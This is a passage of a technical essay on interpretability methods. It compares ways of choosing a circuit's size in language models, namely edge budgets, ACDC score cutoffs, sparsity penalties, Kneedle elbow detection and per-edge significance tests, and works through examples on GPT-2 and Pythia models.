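A budget limits how much someone has to read and makes it fairer to compare how much circuits overlap. A common measure of overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one circuit has 500 edges and the other 2,000, this can't exceed 25%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. For two circuits of equal size it can reach 100%, and two random selections of 5% of the edges would score about 2.6%. A fixed budget therefore let Rai and colleagues compare overlap across 136 pairs of task variants.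 The median overlap was 45% where neither circuit worked on the other's variant and 54% where both did.

The drawback of fixing the edge budget is that faithfulness varies from task to task. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 5% of edges gave a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition. They gave only 0.60 on entity binding, where a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the contents of one box. Only the addition circuit would meet an 80% threshold.

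A budget can also be too large, and one of Rai and colleagues' results suggests that 5% was more than addition needed. They ranked the edges on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts and again kept 5%. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, even though it left out more than half of that circuit's edges (only 43% of its own edges came from there). The new edges may have made up for some of the missing ones, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the entity-binding circuit alone scored 0.12 on addition. On entity binding, the mixed circuit scored 0.70, which is higher than the circuit ranked for that task, so a poor ranking may fill a budget with the wrong edges.

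### A cutoff on edge scores

A third approach judges each edge separately and keeps those whose effect exceeds a cutoff. The best-known example is ACDC's threshold τ, which limits how much deleting a single edge may raise the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. Bayat Makou and colleagues recount that on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and these covered all five types of component in the circuit that researchers had found by hand.

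A cutoff applies the same standard to every edge and lets the number of edges vary, so a difference in circuit size between two conditions can be a finding. Bayat Makou and colleagues relied on this when they compared circuits for common and rare tokens. For each of their five Pythia models, they used the same cutoff τ in every condition, so separate tuning could not explain differences between conditions.

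They chose τ in four steps:

1. They ran ACDC with 11 values of τ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 0.000001. The prompts came from a control condition in which tokens appeared about as often as in the training data.
2. They kept the values on the Pareto frontier of circuit size and KL divergence.
3. They discarded circuits that retained less than 80% of the model's accuracy, had a KL divergence of 0.5 or more, or fell outside the size range they expected for the model.
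4. A person chose one of the remaining values.

| Model | τ | Edges kept | Share of all edges | KL divergence | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.00158 | 436 | 32.9% | 0.238 | 85.0% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.00063 | 1,396 | 12.2% | 0.284 | 96.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.00025 | 3,444 | 4.3% | 0.285 | 96.8% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.00158 | 939 | 9.4% | 0.485 | 94.1% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.00063 | 2,097 | 2.6% | 0.499 | 94.1% |

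This procedure is more careful than a bare convention, and it shows where judgement enters. The Pareto frontier removes the clearly inferior circuits, and the researchers use the other criteria to choose among the rest. For the two largest models, the KL divergence is just under the limit of 0.5, and a limit of 0.4 would have forced a different τ for both. The result is also partly circular, because the researchers needed an expected size range before the method could return a size.

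Another limitation is that the cutoff τ applies to one deletion at a time, and thousands of small losses add up. In the table, the finished circuit's KL divergence is about 450 times τ for Pythia-160m and ranges from about 150 to more than 1,100 times τ across the five models, so τ is a poor predictor of how faithful the finished circuit will be.

A value of τ also doesn't reliably carry over from one task to another. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the procedure for subject-verb agreement, the selected τ was about six times larger for Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m, and unchanged for Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b. Moving from one value on their grid to the next changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. A fixed ranking gives circuits of every size at once, but ACDC needs a new run for each τ. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that the full extraction took about 736 GPU-hours,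 which limited how many values they could explore.

### Cutoffs in attribution graphs

Researchers use a different kind of cutoff for attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. An attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are patterns of activity that an auxiliary network extracts from the model and that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each edge estimates how much one node contributes to another. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it.

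Researchers often set the threshold on cumulative influence. They estimate each node's influence on the output, rank the nodes by the absolute size of that influence, and keep the top nodes until their combined influence reaches a chosen share of the total. By default, Anthropic's method keeps the nodes that make up 80% of the influence and the edges that make up 98%. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same defaults for a model that generates images. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a default of 95% for features.

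Unlike an absolute cutoff, a cumulative one adapts to the scale of the scores. The resulting size depends on how evenly influence is spread. In *DifFRACT*, the 80% cutoff left a median of 310 nodes when the target was in the part of the model that processes the image, and 493 when it was in the part that processes text. *DifFRACT* attributes this difference to a few features carrying much of the influence on the image side, while influence on the text side is spread over many.

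The number of features also depends on the share chosen. Elimadi counted how many of 1,612 candidate features made up different shares of the total attribution for IOI in the standard model. It took 48 features to reach 50% of the total, 193 to reach 80%, and 343 to reach 90%. Going from 80% to 90% added 150 features, more than three times the number needed for the first 50%.

A graph that keeps 80% of the influence does not necessarily reproduce 80% of the behaviour, because the influences are linear estimates and summing their absolute values ignores cancellation between positive and negative effects. Measuring faithfulness requires intervening on the model.

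*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses an absolute cutoff instead, dropping every edge whose attribution is below a fixed value, ε. Human experts then derive the final circuit from the remaining edges. The probe-prompting method also has a second stage, which groups related features, typically into 30 to 50 named groups. Both methods use the cutoff to select what to interpret, and a later step determines how much a reader sees.

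### A sparsity penalty

The fourth approach learns the circuit by optimisation. Every edge or component gets a mask, a number between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (normal) that mixes its normal signal with the counterfactual one. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the error low, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. Each mask is then set to either 0 or 1. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) applies this to edges. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, its circuits in GPT-2 have less than half as many edges as those of ACDC or EAP at equal faithfulness. Joint training can account for edges that matter only in combination, which a ranking of single edges misses.

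Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, apply masks to nodes at several scales, from whole attention and MLP blocks down to single neurons. They define the goal as the smallest subgraph whose loss stays within a tolerance ε of the full model's, which is a threshold rule. What they then minimise is a weighted sum:

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{error} + \lambda\times\text{size}$$

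The choice of λ replaces the choice of ε. Haider and colleagues picked λ for each task and model from a few preliminary runs, with values from 0.7 to 0.95. The size and error terms trade off at a ratio of λ to 1 − λ, which is 2.3 at 0.7 and 19 at 0.95, so one end of the range penalises size about eight times as heavily as the other, relative to error.

They also tested how sensitive the results are to λ. Performance stayed stable up to a λ of about 0.975 in GPT-2 and 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B, then dropped sharply. Within each model, the limit was fairly similar across tasks. This supports taking the largest λ that does no serious damage, but someone still has to decide what counts as serious, which amounts to setting a faithfulness threshold.

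The result depends on how the objective defines error and size. Haider and colleagues' error includes the KL divergence from the full model and a second term that rewards the circuit for separating the right answer from the wrong one by a set margin. Their IOI circuit in GPT-2 had a logit difference of 5.01. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full model and Hanna and colleagues measured 3.80, each on their own prompts, so the circuit may well outperform the full model.

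Their size term counts nodes. The IOI circuit kept 34 of 144 attention heads and half of the MLP blocks, fewer nodes than the edge-pruning methods kept. But if every remaining node connects to every later one, the circuit has 6.3% of the edges, more than the circuits from EAP and Edge Pruning. In a further experiment, pruning edges from a node circuit reduced the share of edges from 6.6% to 2.9% while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%, so the penalty on nodes had left many dispensable edges in place.

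### Four settings of one dial

On a smooth curve with diminishing returns, all four rules can select the same circuits. The example below uses an invented model with 32,491 edges and a faithfulness curve of F(k) = 1 − e^(−k/500), and assumes that an edge's score is exactly the faithfulness it adds. Each row describes one circuit in terms of all four rules.

| Faithfulness threshold | Edge budget | Edge-score cutoff | Edges worth spending per unit of error |
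|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 949 (2.9%) | 0.0003 | 3,333 |
| 90% | 1,151 (3.5%) | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 1,498 (4.6%) | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Setting any one of these four numbers determines the other three. The cutoff in the third column is the faithfulness that one more edge must add to be included, and the fourth column is its inverse.

It might seem that optimisation could avoid the choice by making the circuit as small and as accurate as possible at once. A short proof shows why it can't. Let E(k) = 1 − F(k) be the error of the best circuit with *k* edges. Treat *k* as continuous, and suppose that E is smooth, decreasing and strictly convex, so that each further edge removes less error than the one before. The quantity to minimise is size plus a weight μ times error:

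$$J(k) = k + \mu E(k)$$

Pick any size *k\** between zero and the full graph. The slope E′(*k\**) is negative, so μ = −1/E′(*k\**) is a positive weight. With this weight,

$$J'(k^*) = 1 + \mu E'(k^*) = 0.$$

J is strictly convex because E is, so *k\** is its only minimum. Since *k\** could have been any size, every circuit on the frontier is the best one for some weight. Optimisation finds the best circuit for a given weight, but it gives no reason to prefer one weight to another. The same argument holds when the number of edges must be whole, except that each size is optimal for a range of weights, from the gain of the next edge that would be added to the gain of the last edge included.

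The rules differ in what they hold constant when the researcher moves to another task. A threshold holds faithfulness constant and lets the circuit's size change, while a budget holds size constant and lets faithfulness change. A score cutoff or a penalty fixes how much faithfulness an edge must add to be included, and lets both size and total faithfulness change. The appropriate rule depends on what the researcher wants to compare.

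A threshold and a penalty can also select different circuits when the gain in faithfulness per added edge does not fall steadily as the circuit grows. The standard model's IOI curve has a faithfulness of 0.89 at 2,000 edges, 0.91 at 8,000 and 0.98 at 16,000. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 edges takes 3,000 edges per percentage point gained, while going from 2,000 to 16,000 takes about 1,560. Any penalty per edge low enough to favor 8,000 edges over 2,000 favors 16,000 even more, so no such penalty selects the 8,000-edge circuit, though a threshold of 0.91 does. When the penalty on about 1,560 edges equals the benefit of one percentage point, a slight change in the penalty moves the choice from 2,000 edges to 16,000.

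### What a shared number makes comparable

The best argument for a conventional threshold such as 85% is that it can be useful even if it isn't the right number. If everyone applies the same threshold, readers can compare circuit sizes across studies, and no research group can adjust the threshold to suit its result.

Fixing a threshold in advance often works within one study. The animacy study used the same template, score and threshold for all four models, and repeated the discovery with three different sets of prompts. Each model reached the threshold at the same budget every time, and the circuits from different sets overlapped by 80% to 100%. The gap between Qwen 3's budget of 1.74% and the other models' 7–13% is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of discovery prompts. A ranking of models at one threshold can still change at another, as Elimadi's does.

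A shared threshold is much less useful for comparing circuits across studies. Hanna and colleagues averaged the scores over prompts before calculating F, while the animacy study calculated F for each pair of prompts and then averaged. To limit distortion from very small denominators, the animacy study used only pairs on which the model's two scores differed by more than 0.5. It also kept only pairs that the model got right, which were fewer than half of those available for each model. Its score compares the average logits of hundreds of living and non-living nouns, while Hanna and colleagues' IOI score compares two names. These choices may explain some of the difference when the study finds that animacy is less localised than other behaviours, even though both used a threshold of 85%.

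Edge budgets also depend on how the graph is defined. Pythia-160m and GPT-2 Small both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but Bayat Makou and colleagues count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160m, while the usual count for GPT-2 Small is 32,491. Nearly all of the difference arises because they treat a head's query, key and value as a single input. A 5% budget would therefore allow about 573 edges in Pythia-160m and 1,625 in GPT-2 Small.

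## Looking for an elbow

With the elbow rule, the researcher plots faithfulness against circuit size and stops where the curve turns from steep to flat. This stopping point comes from the curve itself, whereas a threshold or a budget is fixed in advance, so the researcher doesn't have to justify a number such as 85%.

The elbow rule comes from cluster analysis. K-means sorts data points into *k* groups, and its error is the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its group. The error falls as *k* grows, whether or not the data contain real groups, so analysts plot it against *k* and look for a bend. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) traces the rule to a 1953 paper by Thorndike, who had doubts about it and imagined readers asking, "But what about your *units*?" Statisticians use a similar chart, the scree plot, to decide how many components to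 keep when they summarise data with many variables.

### Judging the bend by eye

Few circuit studies, if any, state an elbow rule. Those that use the shape of the curve mostly judge it by eye. *Skill Path* (2024), a study of the circuits behind language skills, varied the cutoff for dropping edges and plotted the number of edges and the KL divergence. It favoured the region where the graph enters "a phase of minimal change", but did not define how little change is minimal. Bayat Makou and colleagues also left the final choice to a person. Rai and colleagues plotted faithfulness across circuit sizes but kept to a fixed budget.

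Fok and Ye (2024), in *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data*, object that visual inspection is subjective and not reproducible. The result also depends on how much of the curve is plotted. For example, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which builds circuits from features, shows sizes up to 200 features in the main text and up to 800 in an appendix, because of limited space and a focus on circuits small enough for people to read.

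### Kneedle, step by step

An algorithm at least makes the choice repeatable. A common one is Kneedle, which Satopää and colleagues published in 2011 and which the Python package kneed implements. For a rising curve, it works as follows:

1. Smooth the curve to reduce noise.
2. Rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1 over the plotted range.
3. At each size, subtract the horizontal position from the height. This gives the gap between the curve and the diagonal.
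4. Take the size with the largest gap.

In symbols, the gap at *k* edges is

$$g(k) = \frac{F(k)-F_{\min}}{F_{\max}-F_{\min}} - \frac{k-k_{\min}}{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}$$

The full algorithm can also return several bends. It counts a local peak in the gap as a bend if the gap then falls far enough, and the user sets how far with a sensitivity parameter. The calculations below skip the smoothing and take the largest gap.

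On Elimadi's IOI curve for the standard model, F runs from −1.08 to 1.00, a range of 2.08, and the sizes run from 1 to 32,491. At 1,000 edges, F is 0.87, so the height is 1.95 / 2.08 = 0.938, the horizontal position is 999 / 32,490 = 0.031, and the gap between them is 0.907. If the plot stops at 4,000 edges, the highest F is 0.90 and the range is 1.98. The height at 1,000 edges is then 1.95 / 1.98 = 0.985, the horizontal position is 999 / 3,999 = 0.250, and the gap falls to 0.735.

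| Edges | F | Gap, full plot | Gap, plot ending at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.665 | 0.643 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.854 | **0.786** |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | **0.907** | 0.735 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.886 | 0.495 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.829 | 0.000 |

The full plot puts the elbow at 1,000 edges, while the shorter one, using the same measurements, puts it at 512, where F is only 0.73. The next table repeats the calculation for both models and adds a plot that ends at 1,000 edges, the largest size that Hanna and colleagues usually tried.

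| Plot ends at | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128 edges (F = 0.13) | 256 edges (F = 0.20) |
| 4,000 | 512 edges (F = 0.73) | 1,000 edges (F = 0.91) |
| 32,491 | 1,000 edges (F = 0.87) | 1,000 edges (F = 0.91) |

On the middle plot, the standard model seems to need half as many edges as the robust one, but on the full plot they tie. The tie is fragile because, for the robust model, 1,000 edges beat 2,000 by only 0.0005, which is less than the rounding in the published values.

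Elimadi draws the curve with edges on a logarithmic scale. Over the full range, this also puts the elbow at 1,000 edges for both models. But if the logarithmic plot stops at 4,000 edges, the largest gap for the standard model is at 8 edges, where F is −0.23. The curve has a brief bump there, and the logarithmic scale spreads small circuits over much more of the plot. The version of Kneedle that reports several bends can report the same bump even on the full linear plot. With a sensitivity of 1, it reports a bend once the gap has fallen by the average spacing between points (here 1/15, or 0.07), and the gap falls from 0.41 at 8 edges to 0.14 at 16. A program that returns the first bend would therefore return 8 edges, unless smoothing had removed the bump.

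### The plotting range sets a price

The reason for these shifts is easier to see in another elbow detector. Morgado, Martino and San Millán-Castillo (2022), in *Universal and Automatic Elbow Detection for Learning the Effective Number of Components*, start from an error curve V(k) that falls from V(0) to zero at *k*ₘₐₓ. They draw one straight line from the start of the curve to a candidate point and another from there to the end, then choose the point that minimises the area under the two lines. The area works out to be proportional to

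$$\frac{V(k)}{V(0)} + \frac{k}{k_{\max}}$$

Multiplying by V(0) turns this into V(k) + λk, with λ = V(0)/*k*ₘₐₓ. The elbow therefore minimises error plus a fixed penalty per edge. This is the same kind of trade-off as a sparsity penalty, except that the range of the plot determines λ. Kneedle makes the same trade-off, because maximising its gap means adding edges for as long as they raise faithfulness faster, on average, than the diagonal rises.

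The diagonal's slope sets the maximum number of edges Kneedle will add to gain one percentage point of faithfulness. On the full plot for the standard model, faithfulness rises by 208 percentage points over 32,490 edges, so the limit is 156 edges per point. On the plot that ends at 4,000 edges, the limit is only 20. Going from 512 to 1,000 edges takes about 35 edges per point, which is within the first limit but above the second.

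For the robust model, going from 1,000 to 2,000 edges takes 167 edges per point of faithfulness, just above the limit of 164 set by the full plot, so the result was almost a tie. Morgado and colleagues' detector starts from an empty model, which for a circuit means F = 0. This reduces the vertical range from 198 points to 100 and raises the limit to 325 edges per point, so the detector picks 2,000 edges. For the standard model, it still picks 1,000.

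Morgado and colleagues prove that changing the units of either axis leaves the elbow where it was. They also defend the dependence on *k*ₘₐₓ, which they define as the size beyond which the error stops falling. If later components still reduce the error, they argue, a good rule should include more of them. This is reasonable when most candidates are useless and the error does stop falling. But a faithfulness curve often rises slowly all the way to the full graph, and then *k*ₘₐₓ is the number of edges in the graph, which depends on how finely the researcher has divided the model into nodes and edges.

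The same group later dropped the single penalty. Martino, San Millán-Castillo and Morgado (2023), in *Spectral information criterion for automatic elbow detection*, try every value of λ, from zero up to the value at which an empty model is best. Each size that wins for some range of λ counts as an elbow, with a weight equal to its share of the whole range. Applying this to the standard model's IOI curve, with F = 0 for the empty circuit, leaves five of the 16 measured sizes:

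| Edges | Best when one percentage point is worth | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 7 to 35 edges | 80% |
| 1,000 | 35 to 500 edges | 19% |
| 2,000 | 500 to about 1,560 edges | 1% |
| 16,000 | about 1,560 to 8,250 edges | 0.4% |
| 32,491 | more than about 8,250 edges | 0.1% |

This is more informative than a single elbow because it shows how much a reader's priorities would have to change to alter the choice. The weights are less reliable because they count equal steps in λ as equally important, which favours 512 edges. In proportional terms, 1,000 edges is the more robust choice. It stays best while the exchange rate changes by a factor of 14, compared with 5 for 512 edges.

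Martino and colleagues also suggest a rule for reducing the set to one model, but other fields have found no settled way to choose. *Adaptive-Elbow Graph Traversal for Schema Retrieval in Text-to-SQL* (2026), which uses elbows to decide how many database tables to retrieve for a question, calls the choice among several local maxima an open problem. *Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026) uses an elbow to separate easy images from hard ones. It finds a first elbow, repeats the search on the points after it, and uses the second elbow because that worked better in practice. Doing the same on the standard model's IOI curve would raise the chosen circuit size from 1,000 edges to 16,000.

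### A curve with no bend to find

An elbow detector also returns a size when the curve has no special point. Suppose the error falls as a power of circuit size, E(k) = k^(−a), and the plot runs from 1 to K. Kneedle's gap is then

$$g(k) = \frac{1-k^{-a}}{1-K^{-a}} - \frac{k-1}{K-1}$$

The gap is largest where its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{a\,k^{-a-1}}{1-K^{-a}} = \frac{1}{K-1}$$

Solving for *k* gives

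$$k^* = \left[\frac{a(K-1)}{1-K^{-a}}\right]^{1/(a+1)}$$

Because g is concave, this is its only maximum. For large K, the elbow grows roughly in proportion to K^(1/(a+1)), so it never settles, however far the plot extends. With a = 0.5, the axes and the range give these elbows:

| Axes | K = 1,000 | K = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 64 edges | 1,360 edges |
| Logarithmic size, linear error | 13 edges | 33 edges |
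| Both logarithmic | none | none |

On linear axes, the shorter plot stops at an error of about 12.5% and the longer one at 2.7%. On logarithmic axes, the curve becomes the straight line log E = −a log k, so every point lies on the diagonal. The bend on the linear plot therefore comes from the choice of axes. A researcher who suspects this kind of curve can check by plotting the error (1 − F) against the size, with both on logarithmic scales.

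Transforming the error has a similar effect. Schubert argues that the square root of the clustering error is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the data. Taking a square root never changes which of two circuits has the smaller error, but on the linear plot with K = 1,000 it moves the elbow from 64 edges to 97.

### Where the rule works

Some curves do have a corner. In a hypothetical model where 50 strong edges raise faithfulness evenly to 0.95 and the other 32,441 add the last 0.05 evenly, Kneedle picks 50 edges on any plot that extends past 50, whether the size axis is linear or logarithmic. The rate at which Kneedle trades faithfulness against edges still changes with the range, but it always falls between the faithfulness gained per strong edge and the faithfulness gained per weak edge.

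Elimadi's Greater-Than curves come close to this. For both models, the largest gap is at 128 or 256 edges, whether the plot ends at 1,000, 4,000 or 32,491 edges and whether the size axis is linear or logarithmic. F is between 0.88 and 0.94 at those sizes. The two sizes differ by a factor of two, which is no more than the spacing between measured sizes.

Other circuits have even sharper bends. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade text. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the signal behind the grade, and in Google's Gemma-3-27B one circuit levelled off after five edges. Of the other four curves, two stayed near zero, one climbed slowly, and one rose partway and drifted back down. An elbow detector could return a size for all four, so someone should look at the curve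 before running one.

Kneedle's settings matter less when the bends are clear. *Do Data Center Network Metrics Predict Application-Facing Performance?* (2024) added a minimum curvature to Kneedle and raised it across 1,520 combinations of network, traffic type, performance measure and setting. The change had no effect in 82% of them. In the rest, the bend moved or disappeared without a fixed pattern, and the paper recommends that users test their setting by experiment.

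A clear bend can reflect a limit of the method used to rank features rather than the end of the circuit. One of the methods in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* scores features by ablating them one at a time, and most features get a score of exactly zero. After an average of about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B, the method runs out of nonzero scores and ranks the rest at random. Its curve flattens from there, although gradient-based rankings continue to improve.

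Faithfulness can also level off before the circuit is complete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits made of individual neurons for 16 story prompts. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits reached that level, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less of its original value in only 11. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but other pathways could still produce it when that circuit was ablated. A plot of the damage from ablation would flatten later than the faithfulness curve, so its elbow would be at a larger circuit size.

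### What clustering offers instead

Schubert wants researchers to stop using the elbow rule, and suggests that reviewers should probably reject conclusions that depend on it. The main evidence is a test on five artificial data sets, each tested over a shorter and a longer range of *k*. Three well-separated clusters gave a clear bend at *k* = 3, but data with no clusters produced a very similar plot.

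| Data | Clusters present | Kneedle, shorter range | Kneedle, longer range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-separated groups | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Overlapping groups | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Many groups | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| Uniform scatter | none | 4 | 5 |
| Single normal distribution | none | 4 | 6 |

Schubert recommends three alternatives. The variance ratio criterion compares variation between clusters with variation within them, adjusting for the number of clusters and data points. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter, derived from a statistical model of the data. The gap statistic compares the error with the error from clustering random data, to account for the fall in error that adding clusters produces even in random data. A corrected version of BIC gave the right answer for all five data sets at both ranges. The gap statistic did worse, finding 14 and 21 clusters in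 the uniform scatter.

None of these applies directly to circuits. The variance ratio requires clusters, and BIC requires a likelihood (the probability that a model assigns to the data), which F(k) does not provide. In Morgado and colleagues' comparison, BIC's penalty per parameter is the logarithm of the number of data points, while an elbow detector's is the height of the plot divided by its width.

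The idea behind the gap statistic is easier to adapt. A researcher could also rank the edges at random, measure faithfulness at each size under both rankings, and choose the size with the largest gap between them. Extending the plot would then change the answer only if one of the new sizes had a larger gap. But if random circuits stay near zero faithfulness until they contain most of the graph, the gap would keep growing along the plateau and could be largest at thousands of edges.

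## Testing whether each edge belongs

Threshold, budget and elbow rules all judge a circuit as a whole. A researcher can instead test the edges one at a time and keep those that affect the behaviour. The size of the circuit is then the number of edges that pass, which seems at first to remove the need to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

### Comparing an edge with random ones

Deleting almost any edge changes the score slightly, so a test needs some measure of how much change an irrelevant edge would cause. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, obtained one by adding edges that they assumed to be irrelevant. Their minimality test has four steps:

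1. Delete one edge from the circuit and record the average absolute change in the score across the prompts.
2. Put the edge back, add a random path through the model that includes at least one new edge, delete one of the new edges, and record the change in the same way.
3. Repeat the second step 1,000 times, or 10,000 times for circuits in GPT-2 Small.
4. Count how often deleting the circuit's own edge caused a larger change than deleting a random one.

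Shi and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that the edge matters, meaning that it beats more than 90% of random edges. They call the edge unnecessary only if it beats too few random edges to fit this hypothesis. A single unnecessary edge makes the circuit fail.

Testing many edges produces false alarms, so the test divides the 5% significance level by the number of edges tested (the Bonferroni correction). For a circuit of 1,000 edges, this leaves a level of 0.005% per edge. An edge then fails if it beats fewer than about 88.8% of 10,000 random edges, or fewer than about 86% of 1,000. The sample is the set of random edges, not prompts, and a larger sample raises the threshold toward 90% but never past it.

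Shi and colleagues present the test as a principled way to set τ, the deletion threshold in ACDC. The test ties τ to something measurable, but the 90% cutoff is still a choice. Raising it to 99% would remove more edges.

### Six published circuits

They applied this test and several others to six circuits. Two are ground-truth circuits in models compiled with Tracr, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of x's. The other four come from trained models. The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 Small.

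Two of the other tests are as strict as the minimality test. The equivalence test counts the prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the model, and its null hypothesis is that the true share lies between 40% and 60%. For the independence test, Shi and colleagues ablated the circuit and checked whether the remaining model's scores still rose and fell with the full model's. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are unrelated, as they should be if the circuit performed the whole task.

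| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence reversal (compiled) | identical scores | 1.00 | passes |
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | identical scores | 1.00 | passes |
| Induction | 3% | 0.67 | passes |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | conflicting results |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | fails |
| Greater-Than | 7% | below 0.001 | fails |

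The compiled circuits meet all three criteria. Of the circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit meets even two. The equivalence test is harsh because it counts wins and ignores margins. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would beat it on 0% of them and fail. The independence test may have been too lenient with the induction circuit. A circuit passes when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely with little data, and the induction data set has only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this test misses a real connection.

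In the main text, they report that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but in an appendix they say that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones. They also found that they could delete a few of its edges without affecting faithfulness. Their explanation is that the random edges in that small model all had effects close to zero. An edge can therefore differ clearly from random edges and still make no practical difference.

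The failures were larger in GPT-2 Small. Shi and colleagues deleted edges one after another, starting with those that had the smallest effect, and could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of the IOI circuit with little change in faithfulness. This is the most useful result for choosing a size because researchers had treated both circuits as reference answers when evaluating discovery algorithms.

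A comparison with random circuits was much less informative about size, because the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Measuring the damage from ablation was also problematic, because ablating either circuit changed the score more than ablating the whole model did when the replacement values came from other prompts, though not when they were zeros.

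### One cutoff for the whole model

Testing every edge in a model, rather than only those in a proposed circuit, makes false alarms a bigger problem. If none of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still select about 1,625 of them. The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false selection, to 5% by testing each edge at a level of about 0.0000015.

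*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) proposes a method of this kind. According to its abstract, the method selects edges by their marginal contribution, using a single cutoff for the whole model, and controls the family-wise error rate with a second cutoff based on a null hypothesis. It also adjusts the scores for their variance and preserves paths through the network so that the selected edges connect.

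The website Paper Notes, in a summary under the same title, describes a different procedure and mentions no null hypothesis. It says the user sets a target, such as keeping 95% of the model's behaviour, and a binary search finds the highest cutoff that meets it. For IOI in GPT-2, the search took about 15 evaluations and kept about 750 edges. If the summary is right, a faithfulness threshold determines the circuit's size, and any control of false selections is an additional filter.

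The figure of 750 edges is far below the 16,000 that Elimadi's standard model needed for 95%, but the two studies used different scores. Paper Notes also lists how much the circuit's loss exceeded the full model's at three sizes. The excess was 2.72 with 75 edges, 0.76 with 750 and 1.14 with 1,500, so the largest circuit was not the most accurate.

Other methods test whether an edge is selected consistently, as Nikankin and colleagues did with bootstrapped scores. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses repeated subsampling to give provable robustness guarantees for circuits from any discovery algorithm. On image classifiers, the certified circuits were smaller than uncertified ones and reproduced the model's behaviour better. The guarantees still depend on two settings, a probability threshold and the probability of deletion during subsampling.

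### More prompts, more edges

The main objection to selecting edges by statistical significance is that significance depends on the amount of data as well as on the edge. Suppose that deleting an edge lowers the logit difference by an amount that varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over *n* prompts then has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and it differs significantly from zero at the 5% level if it exceeds

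$$1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 200 prompts, this limit is about 0.07. To bring it down to 0.01, the researcher needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 9{,}600$$

With about 9,600 prompts, an edge whose true effect is exactly at the limit of 0.01 reaches significance only about half the time. Detecting it with 80% probability takes about 19,600 prompts. Correcting for 32,491 tests raises the factor of 1.96 to about 4.8 and the 9,600 prompts to about 58,000. Small effects can still be detected after the correction, given enough prompts.

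On IOI, an effect of 0.01 is about 0.3% of GPT-2 Small's average logit difference. With 100,000 prompts, even an effect of about 0.003 would be significant. Few edges in a trained network are likely to have an effect of exactly zero, so the circuit of significant edges would keep growing as prompts were added, possibly until it included most of the graph. Two researchers who correctly applied the test to the same model and task, but with different numbers of prompts, would report circuits of different sizes.

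The usual reply is to test each edge's effect against the smallest effect that matters instead of against zero. The researcher must then also decide whether to include an edge only if the data show that its effect is large enough, or to keep it unless the data show that its effect is too small.

The next table uses an invented model with 32,491 edges. Deleting the strongest edge changes the logit difference by 1, the second strongest by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on. The smallest effect that matters is 0.036, or 1% of the logit difference, roughly the smallest contribution for which Wang and colleagues kept a head. The table assumes that each measured effect equals the true one. The test against zero is two-sided and the other two are one-sided. All three use the 5% level with no correction for multiple tests.

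| Prompts | Edges shown to differ from zero | Edges shown to exceed 0.036 | Edges not shown to fall below 0.036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 10 | 32,491 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 16 | 100 |
| 9,600 | 100 | 22 | 36 |
| 100,000 | 322 | 25 | 29 |

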